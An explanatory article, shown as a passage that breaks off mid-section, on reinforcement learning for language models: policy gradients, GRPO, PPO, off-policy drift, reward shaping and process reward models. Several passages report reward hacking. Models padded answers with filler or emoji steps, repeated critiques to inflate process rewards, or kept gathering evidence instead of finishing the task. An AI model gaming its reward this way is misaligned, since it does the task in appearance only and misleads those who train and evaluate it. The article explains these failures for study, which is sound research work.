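# Dense rewards and off-policy drift in reinforcement learning for language models

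## Rewards, samples and updates in language model training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model writes an answer to, say, a mathematics problem, a checking program marks the answer right or wrong, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make right answers more likely. Unlike supervised fine-tuning, the main alternative, reinforcement learning doesn't need example answers to copy, only a way to score the model's answers. Since OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, it has become one of the most expensive parts of building a model. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, says it uses more computing power than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text. His example is Beam, a model whose reinforcement learning ran for four weeks on about 10,500 processors and produced more than 100 million sampled answers.

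The reward usually comes once, at the end of an answer that can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Dense rewards are meant to address this scarcity of feedback by scoring individual tokens, steps or turns before the end. The formula for the update holds only if the answers come from the exact model being trained, which is almost never quite true in large training runs. How dense rewards behave on samples from a slightly different model is less well understood.

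### Text as a sequence of choices

A language model writes one token at a time. It takes the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything written so far, and computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A random draw picks the next token, which joins the prefix. Reinforcement learning has its own words for these parts: the model is the *policy*, the prefix is the *state*, the token is the *action*, and one complete sampled answer is a *rollout*. If $x$ is the prompt and $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ the answer, a policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ gives the answer the probability

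$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The single score at the end, $R(x, y)$, is the *outcome reward*. On a mathematics problem it is typically 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

This is the token-level formulation. Zhang's survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) also describes a turn-level formulation for agents, which act over many turns through tools such as a browser or a command line. There the action is the model's whole message in one turn. *SPROUT* (2026), a system for training software engineering agents, uses a typical version. Its state is the environment after all earlier tool calls have finished, together with the conversation history that the agent's software has kept, and its action is one message containing reasoning and tool calls. Adding a token to a prefix has only one possible result, whereas a tool call can return something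 unpredictable, and the agent may see only part of what the call changed. A turn also still consists of tokens, so finding out which turn mattered leaves open which tokens within it did.

### One round of training

Most systems keep two copies of the model. The *sampler* runs in an inference engine, software built to generate text fast, and the *trainer* runs in a separate training engine that can compute gradients. A round goes roughly as follows in the account of Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*:

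1. The sampler takes a batch of prompts and writes a group of answers to each. One 32-billion-parameter experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 32 questions and 16 answers per question, so 512 answers for each update.
2. A checker compares each final answer with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against tests. Where no such check exists, a learned reward model supplies the score.
3. The system turns scores into *advantages*, numbers for how much better or worse each answer did than expected.
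4. The trainer computes a gradient from the answers and their advantages, and the optimiser changes the weights.
5. The system copies the new weights to the sampler, and the next round begins.

### The policy gradient and the baseline

The aim is to raise the expected reward, $J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}[R(x,y)]$. The obstacle is that a checker has no derivative: nothing in "wrong answer" indicates which weight to change. The policy gradient gets round this by differentiating the probabilities and leaving the reward alone:

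$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) \right].$$

Each term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in weight space that makes one sampled token more likely. The reward decides how far to go in that direction. REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, applies the formula to sampled answers and subtracts a *baseline* $b$ from the reward:

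$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R(x,y) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. With rewards of 0 and 1 and no baseline, the update pushes up every right answer and ignores every wrong one. With the average reward as baseline it also pushes wrong answers down, and the update varies less from one batch to the next.

Subtracting a baseline looks as if it should change what the model learns. It does not, provided that $b$ does not depend on the token drawn and that the samples come from the current model. At any prefix, the baseline's expected contribution is

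$$b \sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v) = b \sum_v \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(v) = b\, \nabla_\theta 1 = 0,$$

where $v$ runs over the vocabulary. The probabilities always sum to one, so pushing up every token in proportion to how often it occurs cancels out. Take a vocabulary of two tokens, "yes" with probability 0.8 and "no" with 0.2, and a reward of 1 whatever the model writes. Drawing "yes" raises the logit of "yes" (the raw number from which the model computes the probability) by 0.2 units, and drawing "no" lowers it by 0.8. On average that is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.

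The baseline may depend on the prefix, and a natural choice is the *value function*, $V$, which is the expected final reward from that prefix. Subtracting it gives the advantage in its exact sense, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$. Nobody knows $V$ exactly for a language model. One can train a second network, a *critic*, to estimate it at every token, or train without a critic.

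### Group-relative advantages, with four answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) took the option of doing without. A critic is usually about as large as the policy, which makes it expensive, and it is hard to train to accuracy at every token when only the last one receives a reward. The method that paper introduced, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), replaces the critic with a comparison between answers to the same question. For a group of $G$ answers with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$,

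$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the sampler generates four answers, two of which give the correct result, 408. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the mean reward is 0.5. Each reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5. The normalized reward is therefore (1 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +1 for a correct answer and (0 − 0.5) / 0.5 = −1 for a wrong one.

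| Answer | Text | Reward | Advantage of every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 340 + 68 = 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 2 | 340 + 64 = 404. No, 17 × 4 is 68, so 408 | 1 | +1 |
| 3 | 340 + 58 = 398 | 0 | −1 |
| 4 | 20 × 24 = 480, minus 62 is 418 | 0 | −1 |

The update makes both the mistake in Answer 2, "64", and the correction that follows it more likely. Answer 4 starts with a correct step, 20 × 24 = 480, and goes wrong only when it subtracts 62 instead of 72, but the correct step gets −1 like the rest of the answer.

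*OR Else* (2026) notes that the advantages depend on the group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by $G - 1$ instead of $G$ would turn ±1 into ±0.87 in this example. With one right answer out of four, the right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so rare successes get large weights. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal, although generating it took as much compute as any other group. The group mean also includes the answer being evaluated, so it is not strictly a baseline. Marek and Ryabinin (2026), in *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning*, point out that, without the division by the standard deviation, this only shrinks the expected gradient by a factor of $1 - 1/G$, or three quarters in a group of four, without changing its direction.

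### Reusing samples: the importance ratio and PPO's clip

Training is *on-policy* when the model that wrote the samples is the model under update, and *off-policy* when the two differ. Even a system that starts each round with identical copies goes off-policy as soon as it makes a second update on the same samples. The standard tool for this situation is the *importance ratio*, the trainer's probability for a sampled token divided by the sampler's. Writing $\mu$ for the sampler,

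$$\rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}.$$

If the sampler drew a token with probability 0.10 and the trainer now gives it 0.12, the ratio is 1.2. The trainer would produce that token 1.2 times as often, so the sample should get a weight of 1.2.

The exact weight for a whole answer is the product of all its token ratios, which can become very large or very small when the answer is long. If every ratio in a 10,000-token answer were 1.001, the product would be about 22,000. Most algorithms therefore weight each token by its own ratio. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that this token-level update is a first-order approximation to the update that would optimise the whole answer's reward. The approximation is sound while the trainer and sampler stay close, and gets worse as they diverge.

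Proximal policy optimization (PPO) deals with the danger by limiting how much a batch of samples can move the model. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_t\left[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_t\big)\right],$$

with $\varepsilon$ at, say, 0.2. The denominator of the ratio is the model as it was before the updates, which they take to be the model that produced the samples. Consider a token with a positive advantage that had probability 0.10 at the start. Updates raise its probability until the ratio passes 1.2, that is, until the trainer gives it more than 0.12. There the objective goes flat, and the token contributes nothing further. A token with a negative advantage stops contributing below 0.08. If an update has moved a token the wrong way, the minimum keeps the unclipped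 term, so later updates can still pull it back.

Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1. Clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82. Repeated updates with no limit averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. GRPO keeps the clipping and changes only the source of the advantages, which PPO normally takes from a critic.

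### One score for thousands of tokens

The four answers above are each a line long, but real answers are longer and have grown quickly. *DeepSeekMath* capped them at 1,024 tokens in early 2024, and the *DeepSeek-R1* experiment a year later allowed 32,768. Zhang gives about 500 tokens as typical for a grade-school problem and 10,000 to more than 30,000 for hard competition mathematics, with DeepSeek-R1 averaging about 23,000 on the 2025 AIME, an American competition. Agent tasks commonly take 10 to more than 100 turns and 100,000 to more than 500,000 tokens in total; one software engineering set-up averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Some agent runs use far fewer tokens. Those in *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) averaged 10,979 tokens over 42.5 turns, and *ThunderSync* (2026) allowed up to 300 turns but no more than 16,384 generated tokens.

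A pass-or-fail score carries at most one bit of information, even if the answer is thousands of tokens long. *Credit assignment* is the problem of working out which of those tokens caused the score. Zhang points out that when the whole rollout shares one advantage, the dozens of sound actions that follow a bad tool call in turn 3 get the same penalty as the call itself.

Giving every token the same credit is crude but correct on average. Over enough samples, the updates to a token that doesn't affect the result cancel out, because it appears in right and wrong answers alike, while a token that helps appears more often in right answers. This can take many samples. *Explore More, Drift Less* trained an agent on outcome rewards alone, and its main run used 259,200 rollouts and about 2,690 GPU-hours for a set of 90 tasks. Dense rewards are meant to reduce the number of samples needed by assigning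 credit closer to its cause. However, they can also change which behaviour earns the most reward, unless they take a form called potential-based shaping.

### Samples from another version of the model

The pushes in the "yes" and "no" example cancel only when the samples follow the trainer's own probabilities. If the sampler gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 while the trainer still gives it 0.8, the average push on the logit of "yes" is 0.7 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.8 = −0.10. The update moves the trainer toward the sampler, even though the reward is 1 whatever the model writes and there is nothing to learn. Subtracting a group average would remove the push in this toy case because every rollout scores the same. Marek and Ryabinin explain that in real training the subtraction only weakens the push, because a prefix partway through a promising answer still has a positive expected advantage. The sampler's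 probabilities can differ from the trainer's because the sampler has older weights, or because of numerical differences between the two engines even when the weights are equal.

Strictly on-policy training would shrink the gap, but Lambert writes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it is substantially slower and that perfect synchronisation is technically impossible. Generation is the bottleneck. Gholipour and colleagues cite measurements in which it takes roughly 70% to over 90% of the time in a training step, and they found 49% to 58% in their own tests, where the answers were shorter. The sampler has to generate tokens one after another, whereas the trainer can process a finished answer in parallel. In *Libra* (2026), lengthening sequences from 1,000 to 32,000 tokens raised generation time from 30 to 2,850 seconds, but training time only from 135 to 527 seconds.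 In one agent workload, the longest tenth of rollouts accounted for over half of the generation time, and in a system that waits for a full batch, most processors are idle until the last rollout finishes.

Engineers have two ways to avoid the waiting. The first is to generate samples for several updates at once, as in the *DeepSeek-R1* experiment, which split 8,192 answers into 16 batches. By the last batch, the trainer was 15 updates ahead of the weights that generated the samples. This number of updates is called the *staleness* of a sample. The second is to run generation and training at the same time. In *Miles v0.1* (2026), a training framework, the trainer takes whichever rollouts have finished, and the samplers pause only to install new weights.

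Generating samples takes a lot of compute, so training systems reuse them or generate them in parallel with training. Any dense reward these systems add is therefore computed on samples from an earlier version of the model.

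## When an added reward leaves the goal unchanged

Extra rewards along the way can change which behaviour is best. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider, rewarding it for heading toward a goal without penalising it for heading away. The rider learned to circle the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which added rewards leave the best behaviour unchanged.

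Klassen (2016), in lecture slides with the same title, reduces the problem to a line of states with a goal at one end. Each step gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Adding a bonus of 3 for every step toward the goal raises the reward for a forward step to +2, while a backward step still gives −1. Each round trip forward and back then gives +1, so repeating it forever earns more reward than reaching the goal. If a backward step also incurs a penalty of 3, the round trip gives −2, as it did before the bonus.

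### Potentials and the telescoping sum

Potential-based shaping is the general form of this repair. It gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, the *potential*, which is usually a guess at how promising the state is. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, adds up these rewards over a rollout that passes through states $s_0, \dots, s_N$, with $r_i$ as the original reward at step $i$:

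$$\sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i \big(r_i + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{i+1}) - \Phi(s_i)\big) = \sum_{i=0}^{N-1} \gamma^i r_i + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

When the added rewards are summed over an answer, each intermediate potential is added when the model reaches that state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the first and last potentials remain. The starting potential $\Phi(s_0)$ depends only on the prompt. If the final potential is zero, the added rewards total $-\Phi(s_0)$ for every answer to that prompt. Every policy's expected reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the ranking of policies stays the same however bad the guesses in $\Phi$ are.

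Starting the same sum from an intermediate state $s$ gives $Q'(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \Phi(s)$ for the value of an action after shaping. Shaping subtracts the same amount from the value of every action available in $s$, so the best action stays the same. Klassen notes that this equation holds for the values of any policy, so nearly optimal policies also stay nearly optimal.

Shaping can change which policy is best if the potential is not zero when a rollout ends. Grześ gives an example with two end states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Shaping changes their rewards to $1000\gamma$ and $100 + 10\gamma$, so the first state has the higher reward whenever $\gamma$ exceeds 10/99. He fixes this by setting the potential to zero wherever a rollout stops, including at a step limit. For a language model, this includes answers cut off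 at the token limit, even if they looked promising at that point.

Text differs from the bicycle in that a prefix never comes round again. Without discounting, any set of step scores is then a difference of potentials: take $\Phi$ to be the running total of the scores so far. Everything therefore depends on the end of the answer. The added rewards are harmless if their total is the same for every answer to a prompt, and they can change the goal if it is not. (Splitting the final score itself among the tokens, as the Shapley-value method in Zhang (2025), *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, does, adds nothing to the total.)

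### An example, and what padding does to it

The fourth answer to 17 × 24 in the earlier example began correctly but then had an error in the subtraction. Suppose the potential is an estimate of the chance of a right answer: 0.5 for the question alone, 0.8 after the first step, 0.3 after the error and 0 at the end. There is no discounting, and the outcome reward is 0.

| Step | Potential before and after | Shaping reward | All rewards from here to the end |
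|---|---|---|---|
| 20 × 24 = 480 | 0.5, 0.8 | +0.3 | −0.5 |
| minus 62 | 0.8, 0.3 | −0.5 | −0.8 |
| is 418 | 0.3, 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |

The shaping rewards add up to −0.5. A right answer to the same question would end with 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, which is still exactly 1 more than the wrong answer gets. If the model inserts five filler steps after the first one, such as "480 is an even number", the potential stays at 0.8. Each filler step earns 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, so the total doesn't change. If a scorer instead gave 0.9 for every correct step and training added up the scores, the filler would earn 4.5, compared with 1 for solving the problem.

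In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with PPO. They added the scores of a process reward model (a model trained to judge single steps) to a reward of 5 for a right answer. The model learned to write long strings of short steps, some of them just a single word or emoji. One such answer had a return of 146. The steps with the least content scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but about 30 of them add up to the reward for a right answer. Accuracy on the MATH benchmark was 24.9% before training. Training on the outcome reward alone raised it to 30.6%, while adding the summed step scores lowered it to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data.

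One repair, called Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. The intermediate scores cancel in the sum, which stops the padding, but the first step's score remains, so the model can still gain a little by opening with a high-scoring step. Accuracy was 30.7% with Delta and 31.4% with Delta and a cap on the scores. The outcome reward alone had already reached 30.6%, so most of the benefit came from undoing the damage done by the unrepaired step scores.

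Padding has since appeared in other forms. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), the model being trained writes critiques of answers and earns a process reward for critiques that resemble human ones. Late in training, it repeated the same critique over and over, and the process reward rose while the outcome reward fell. The fix was to have the judge check for repetition first.

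### Shaping as a baseline

The last column of the table shows what shaping does to the policy gradient. If each token gets credit for all the rewards that follow it, the shaping terms collapse to minus the potential of the prefix where the token was chosen. Without discounting, the credit for token $t$ is

$$R(x,y) - \Phi(s_t).$$

This is the final reward minus a baseline that depends only on the prefix, so the expected update is unchanged on samples from the current model. Shaping with full returns therefore adds no information on average about which tokens are good, and can change only the variance. In this sample, the correct first step in the table gets −0.5 because the answer went wrong later.

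Adding a potential can greatly reduce or increase variance. If 80% of continuations from a prefix succeed, the mean square of the credit is 0.8 with no baseline, 0.16 with a potential of 0.8, and 17.8 with a potential of 5. Klassen points out that the best possible value of each state would be an ideal potential, since every state would then have a shaped value of zero under the best policy. For a policy gradient, the natural choice is the current policy's value function.

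To get sharper credit from a potential, an algorithm has to stop summing rewards early. If each step gets only its own reward, the sound first step gets +0.3 and the slip gets −0.5 (third column of the table), which is much closer to how a teacher would mark them. If the potential equals the true value function, this one-step credit is also right on average, because it is the advantage.

With one-step credit, errors in the potential no longer cancel. Suppose two possible next steps lead to a right answer with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7, and the potentials after them are 0.8 and 0.7. One-step credit favours the worse step by 0.1, and more samples don't correct this. Full returns include the actual outcomes, so they would favour the better step, but only after more samples. Many algorithms sum rewards over an intermediate number of steps, accepting some bias to reduce variance.

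### How the guarantee fails in practice

Most hand-made bonuses are not differences of a potential whose value at the end of the rollout is fixed, so they are not guaranteed to leave the goal unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) uses reward functions written by a language model and does not claim that they do. A one-time bonus for reaching a milestone can't accumulate, but it can still change which rollouts score best. Bonuses given at every step are worse because they favour rollouts that run longer and finish later.

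Some methods start from a potential but lose the guarantee because of how they handle the end of the answer. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) uses a reward model's score of the reasoning so far as the potential and gives an invariance theorem. But the added rewards sum to the score of the complete response, which differs between answers, so by Grześ's equation they can change which answer is best.

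The discount factor causes trouble of a different kind. *Length Value Model* (2026) lists the requirement that shaping and the original return use the same one. If the outcome reward has no discount and the shaping term does, the sum no longer telescopes cleanly. With a zero potential at the end, it leaves

$$-\Phi(s_0) - (1-\gamma)\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\Phi(s_i),$$

a charge on every intermediate step that grows with the length of the answer. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of 0.8 throughout, an answer of 100 steps loses about 0.8 on top of the starting potential, most of the value of being right. *SHAPE* (2026) has a length-dependent discount on purpose, to discourage long reasoning that makes little progress. That may well be worth having, but it is a change to the goal.

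Sources disagree about whether the potential can change during training. *Length Value Model* recommends a fixed one, because the standard guarantee does not directly cover a potential that is learned alongside the policy. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) updates its potential throughout training and cites a 2012 result by Devlin and Kudenko that invariance still holds. The telescoping sum suggests that the potential can change between rollouts, but within one rollout the value subtracted on leaving a state must equal the value added on entering it. Otherwise the difference stays in the total.

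Normalising rewards within a group, as GRPO does, can either cancel shaping or distort it. If the system adds up each answer's rewards before subtracting the group mean, the shared $-\Phi(s_0)$ cancels and shaping has no effect. If it normalises the individual step rewards instead, an answer's total depends on its number of steps. For example, suppose two wrong answers to a question with potential 0.5 have three and seven steps. The shaping rewards of each sum to −0.5, so the mean over all ten steps is −0.1. Subtracting that mean adds 0.1 to every step, which changes the totals to −0.2 for the shorter answer and +0.2 for the longer one, so the longer answer is favoured even though both are wrong.

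When step scores are mostly positive, subtracting their mean penalises long answers. *Stop Summation* (2025) tried a step-level baseline like this, and the model ended up writing its whole answer as a single, very long step. Subtracting an average is harmless in *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) because the tasks never end, so the shift changes all values equally. A language model chooses when to end its answer, so the total subtracted depends on how many steps it writes. *TACO* (2026) rewards a tool call by how much it improves a trial answer. It cites the shaping theorem to support the form of this reward, but notes that under GRPO's normalisation the theorem is an argument for the reward's soundness, not a guarantee.

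*Cliff* (2026) shows how strict the conditions on length can be. Its method can give tokens before the first mistake in a wrong answer a fraction $\lambda$ of the credit that tokens in a right answer get. With the answer lengths in its experiments, $\lambda$ must be below about 0.3 to keep right answers ahead of wrong ones. It must be very small to ensure that a wrong answer gains nothing from having more tokens before its first mistake, and the main experiments set it to zero. The paper adds, reasonably, that these extra tokens are a problem only if they are padding, which the judge is meant to detect.

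### The KL penalty, a dense reward that moves the optimum

Many training runs already include a dense reward that is meant to change the goal. They keep a frozen *reference model*, often the model as it was before reinforcement learning, and charge the policy for departing from it. Gao and colleagues, for example, maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[ R(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right].$$

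The expected log-ratio is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The log of a product is a sum, so the penalty splits into one term per token, $-\beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) / \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, a token with probability 0.12 under the policy and 0.10 under the reference receives a penalty of about 0.018. A token that is less likely under the policy than under the reference receives a small bonus. Computing these terms doesn't require a judge, since both models' probabilities are available for every token.

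These terms do not add up to a constant, so the best policy changes. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, give the new optimum:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

If the reference model solves a problem 20% of the time and a right answer earns 1, the optimal policy solves it only about 40% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and more than 99.9% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. The optimal policy keeps the reference model's proportions among the right answers, whereas under the outcome reward alone, a model that always wrote the same right answer would score just as highly. The penalty is dense, but it doesn't help with credit assignment because it contains no information about which tokens led to a right answer.

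### Whether dense rewards are necessary

It seems obvious that learning from a single total must take far more data than learning from a score for every step. Jia and colleagues prove that under certain conditions it does not. Their method takes a fixed set of rollouts with total rewards and fits a step-by-step reward function whose sums match the totals. It then passes the fitted step rewards to any algorithm that expects them. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its estimated reward is at most of the order of

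$$H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of rollouts, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the allowed chance of failure. $C$ measures coverage: it is the largest factor by which $\pi$ takes some action in some state more often than the policy that collected the data.

Surprisingly, $C$ measures coverage of single states and actions, even though the fit matches totals over whole rollouts. Coverage of whole rollouts can be exponentially worse. The proof relies on many rollouts passing through the same state. If the errors before a shared state varied a lot, the errors in the totals would vary too, and the totals would fit poorly. Small errors in the totals therefore imply small errors in the parts.

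The theorem assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that a fixed policy generated the data in advance. Its advantage also largely disappears for text. When the state is the whole prefix, the last state contains the entire answer, so coverage of states reduces to coverage of rollouts, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge in discussing preference training. The coverage ratio can then become enormous over a long answer, just as the product of importance ratios can. So the result removes a general argument that step scores must reduce the data needed, but it doesn't establish that outcome rewards are enough for long answers.

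Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, study a learner that gathers its own data. Their algorithm learns from outcome rewards with only about $H$ times the data that a comparable method needs with step rewards, provided that one distribution can cover the states all candidate policies visit and that the function classes are rich enough. They also construct a family of two-step problems where the number of episodes needed grows with the square of the dimension $d$ of the reward function under step rewards, but at least as fast as $e^{cd}$, for some constant $c$, under outcome rewards. Both results concern what the best algorithm could do. The algorithm in the first result solves a hard optimisation problem at every round and has little in common with PPO or GRPO.

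Jia and colleagues also show that the advantage function of any fixed policy is a safe step reward, because the expected sum of these advantages under the policy being trained differs from that policy's true expected reward only by a constant. For text, this is again potential-based shaping, with the fixed policy's value function as the potential. Using $Q$, the expected final reward after each step, can fail because summing it counts the same expected success once per step, much as happened with the padded answers. They construct a problem where the best policy under the summed $Q$ values loses at least a third of the maximum reward.

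Dense rewards are used in practice to reduce variance and to help exploration. A good potential reduces variance, but helping exploration is harder to reconcile with leaving the goal unchanged. If a model never solves a problem, the outcome reward is always zero, and shaping with full returns also has an expected update of zero because it acts only as a baseline. To guide the search, the algorithm has to either rely on the potential after a few steps, including its errors, or add a bonus that changes the goal. The quality of the potential then matters a great deal. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that for Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated action values, shaping is the same as starting the table at the potential. Starting too low can make the time to find a goal exponential in the size of the problem, while starting high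 keeps it polynomial in deterministic environments.

A bonus that changes the goal can also be temporary. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained a video-editing agent on the outcome reward plus a process reward, which was a judge's score for each turn. With a fixed weight on the process reward, that reward kept rising after update 30 while the outcome reward declined. The agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, and the agent reasoned at greater length and reflected more often than it did under the fixed weight.

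## Rewards from models that judge each step

A checker can mark a final answer, but it can't assess whether "20 × 24 = 480" was a good first step. Many methods therefore use a process reward model, a language model trained to score the latest step given the question and the answer so far. This model works well for choosing among finished answers, but its record as a training reward is mixed because the policy learns to write whatever the model overrates.

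### Steps and human labels

Building a judge starts with deciding where steps begin and end, and most systems use the layout of the text to do this. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, fine-tuned the answering model to put each step on its own line. *The Imitation Game* (2026) instructs the model to write a marker between steps.

People provided the early step labels. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) showed annotators a grade-school problem, a reference solution and a model's answer, and asked them to mark the first major mistake, meaning a step that was wrong or that the model would have to undo to reach the right solution. Steps before the mistake counted as correct and the rest as incorrect, which gave 9,856 labels from 1,560 answers.

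They then used the judge for a simple form of reinforcement learning. The model wrote 96 candidates for each step, the system kept the highest-scoring one and continued from there, and the finished answers became fine-tuning data. The resulting model got 12.9% of final answers wrong, and 3.8% of its right answers contained a faulty step. Training with a judge that had learned only from whether final answers were right gave similar error rates, 12.7% and 3.4%. This second judge's scores agreed better with the human step labels than with the outcome labels it was trained on.

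Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI collected far more labels. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 answers to 12,000 competition-style problems. Annotators marked each step positive, negative or neutral, and the judge learned only from steps up to the first error. A label is most useful when it corrects the judge, so the team looked for answers that the current judge rated highly but that reached a wrong result. In a smaller experiment, random selection needed about 2.6 times as many labels as this method to train an equally good judge.

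Training is ordinary classification. After the last token of step $k$, the judge outputs a probability $s_k$ that the step deserves a positive label $y_k$, and training minimises

$$-\sum_{k=1}^{K} \big[\, y_k \log s_k + (1-y_k)\log(1-s_k) \,\big].$$

The judge scores every step in one pass over the finished answer. Lightman and colleagues ranked answers by the product of these scores, which estimates the probability that every step is correct. Picking the best of 1,860 answers per problem this way solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. They chose not to do reinforcement learning, so the result is only weak evidence of how well the judge would work as a reward.

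In reinforcement learning, the usual method places each step's score as a reward on the step's last token and gives the other tokens zero. PPO or GRPO then computes advantages from these rewards. Some methods instead reduce the scores to one number per answer. *The Imitation Game*, for example, uses the lowest score when it tests existing judges. This number can distinguish a well-reasoned wrong answer from a careless one, but every token in the answer again gets the same advantage.

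### Labels from continuations

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced expensive human labels with estimates that need only the correct final answer. A second model, the *completer*, continues the solution several times from the end of a step. The step's soft label is the fraction of continuations that reach the correct answer, and its hard label is 1 if any of them does and 0 otherwise. Using eight continuations per step, they labelled about 170,000 solutions to grade-school problems and 270,000 to harder ones.

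Hard labels often mark a step as correct when the completer can repair its mistake. In the earlier example, the chance of a right answer to 17 × 24 was still 0.3 after the slip "minus 62". With eight continuations, the probability that at least one succeeds and the slip gets a positive label is $1 - 0.7^8$, or about 94%. With four, the probability is 76%. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they checked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and became less accurate as the number grew, while soft labels moved closer to the human ones. Still, judges trained on either kind performed about equally well.

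A strong model can complete a solution correctly after almost any step, even a wrong one, and a weak model can fail after a correct step. *Athena* (2025) therefore labels each step using completions from both a strong and a weak model, and keeps only the steps on which the two labels agree.

Wang and colleagues also used their judge as a reward for PPO. This raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, from 77.9% to 84.1% on the grade-school math benchmark GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. PPO with a learned judge of whole answers reached 81.8% and 31.3%. They did not test training on the checker's result directly, which weakens the comparison. Gao and colleagues later ran PPO with the checker and found that accuracy on MATH was 30.6% with or without an added learned judge of whole answers.

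### Correct steps and useful steps

A human label records whether a step is correct, and a continuation label estimates the chance of success after it. Neither measures whether the step improved that chance. For example, the filler step "480 is an even number" is correct and leaves the chance of solving 17 × 24 at 0.8, so it scores well under both labels even though it contributes nothing. A wrong step can also be useful if it leads the model to try a better approach.

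Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that a step's reward should be the change it makes to the chance of success. By their account, rewards from automatically labelled judges had until then improved on outcome rewards by only 1–2%. Progress needs a policy to measure it with, since different models have different chances of finishing from the same prefix. They call this policy the *prover*, $\mu$, and credit each step of the trained policy $\pi$ with

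$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \alpha A^{\mu}(s,a), \qquad A^{\mu}(s,a) = Q^{\mu}(s,a) - V^{\mu}(s),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of progress.

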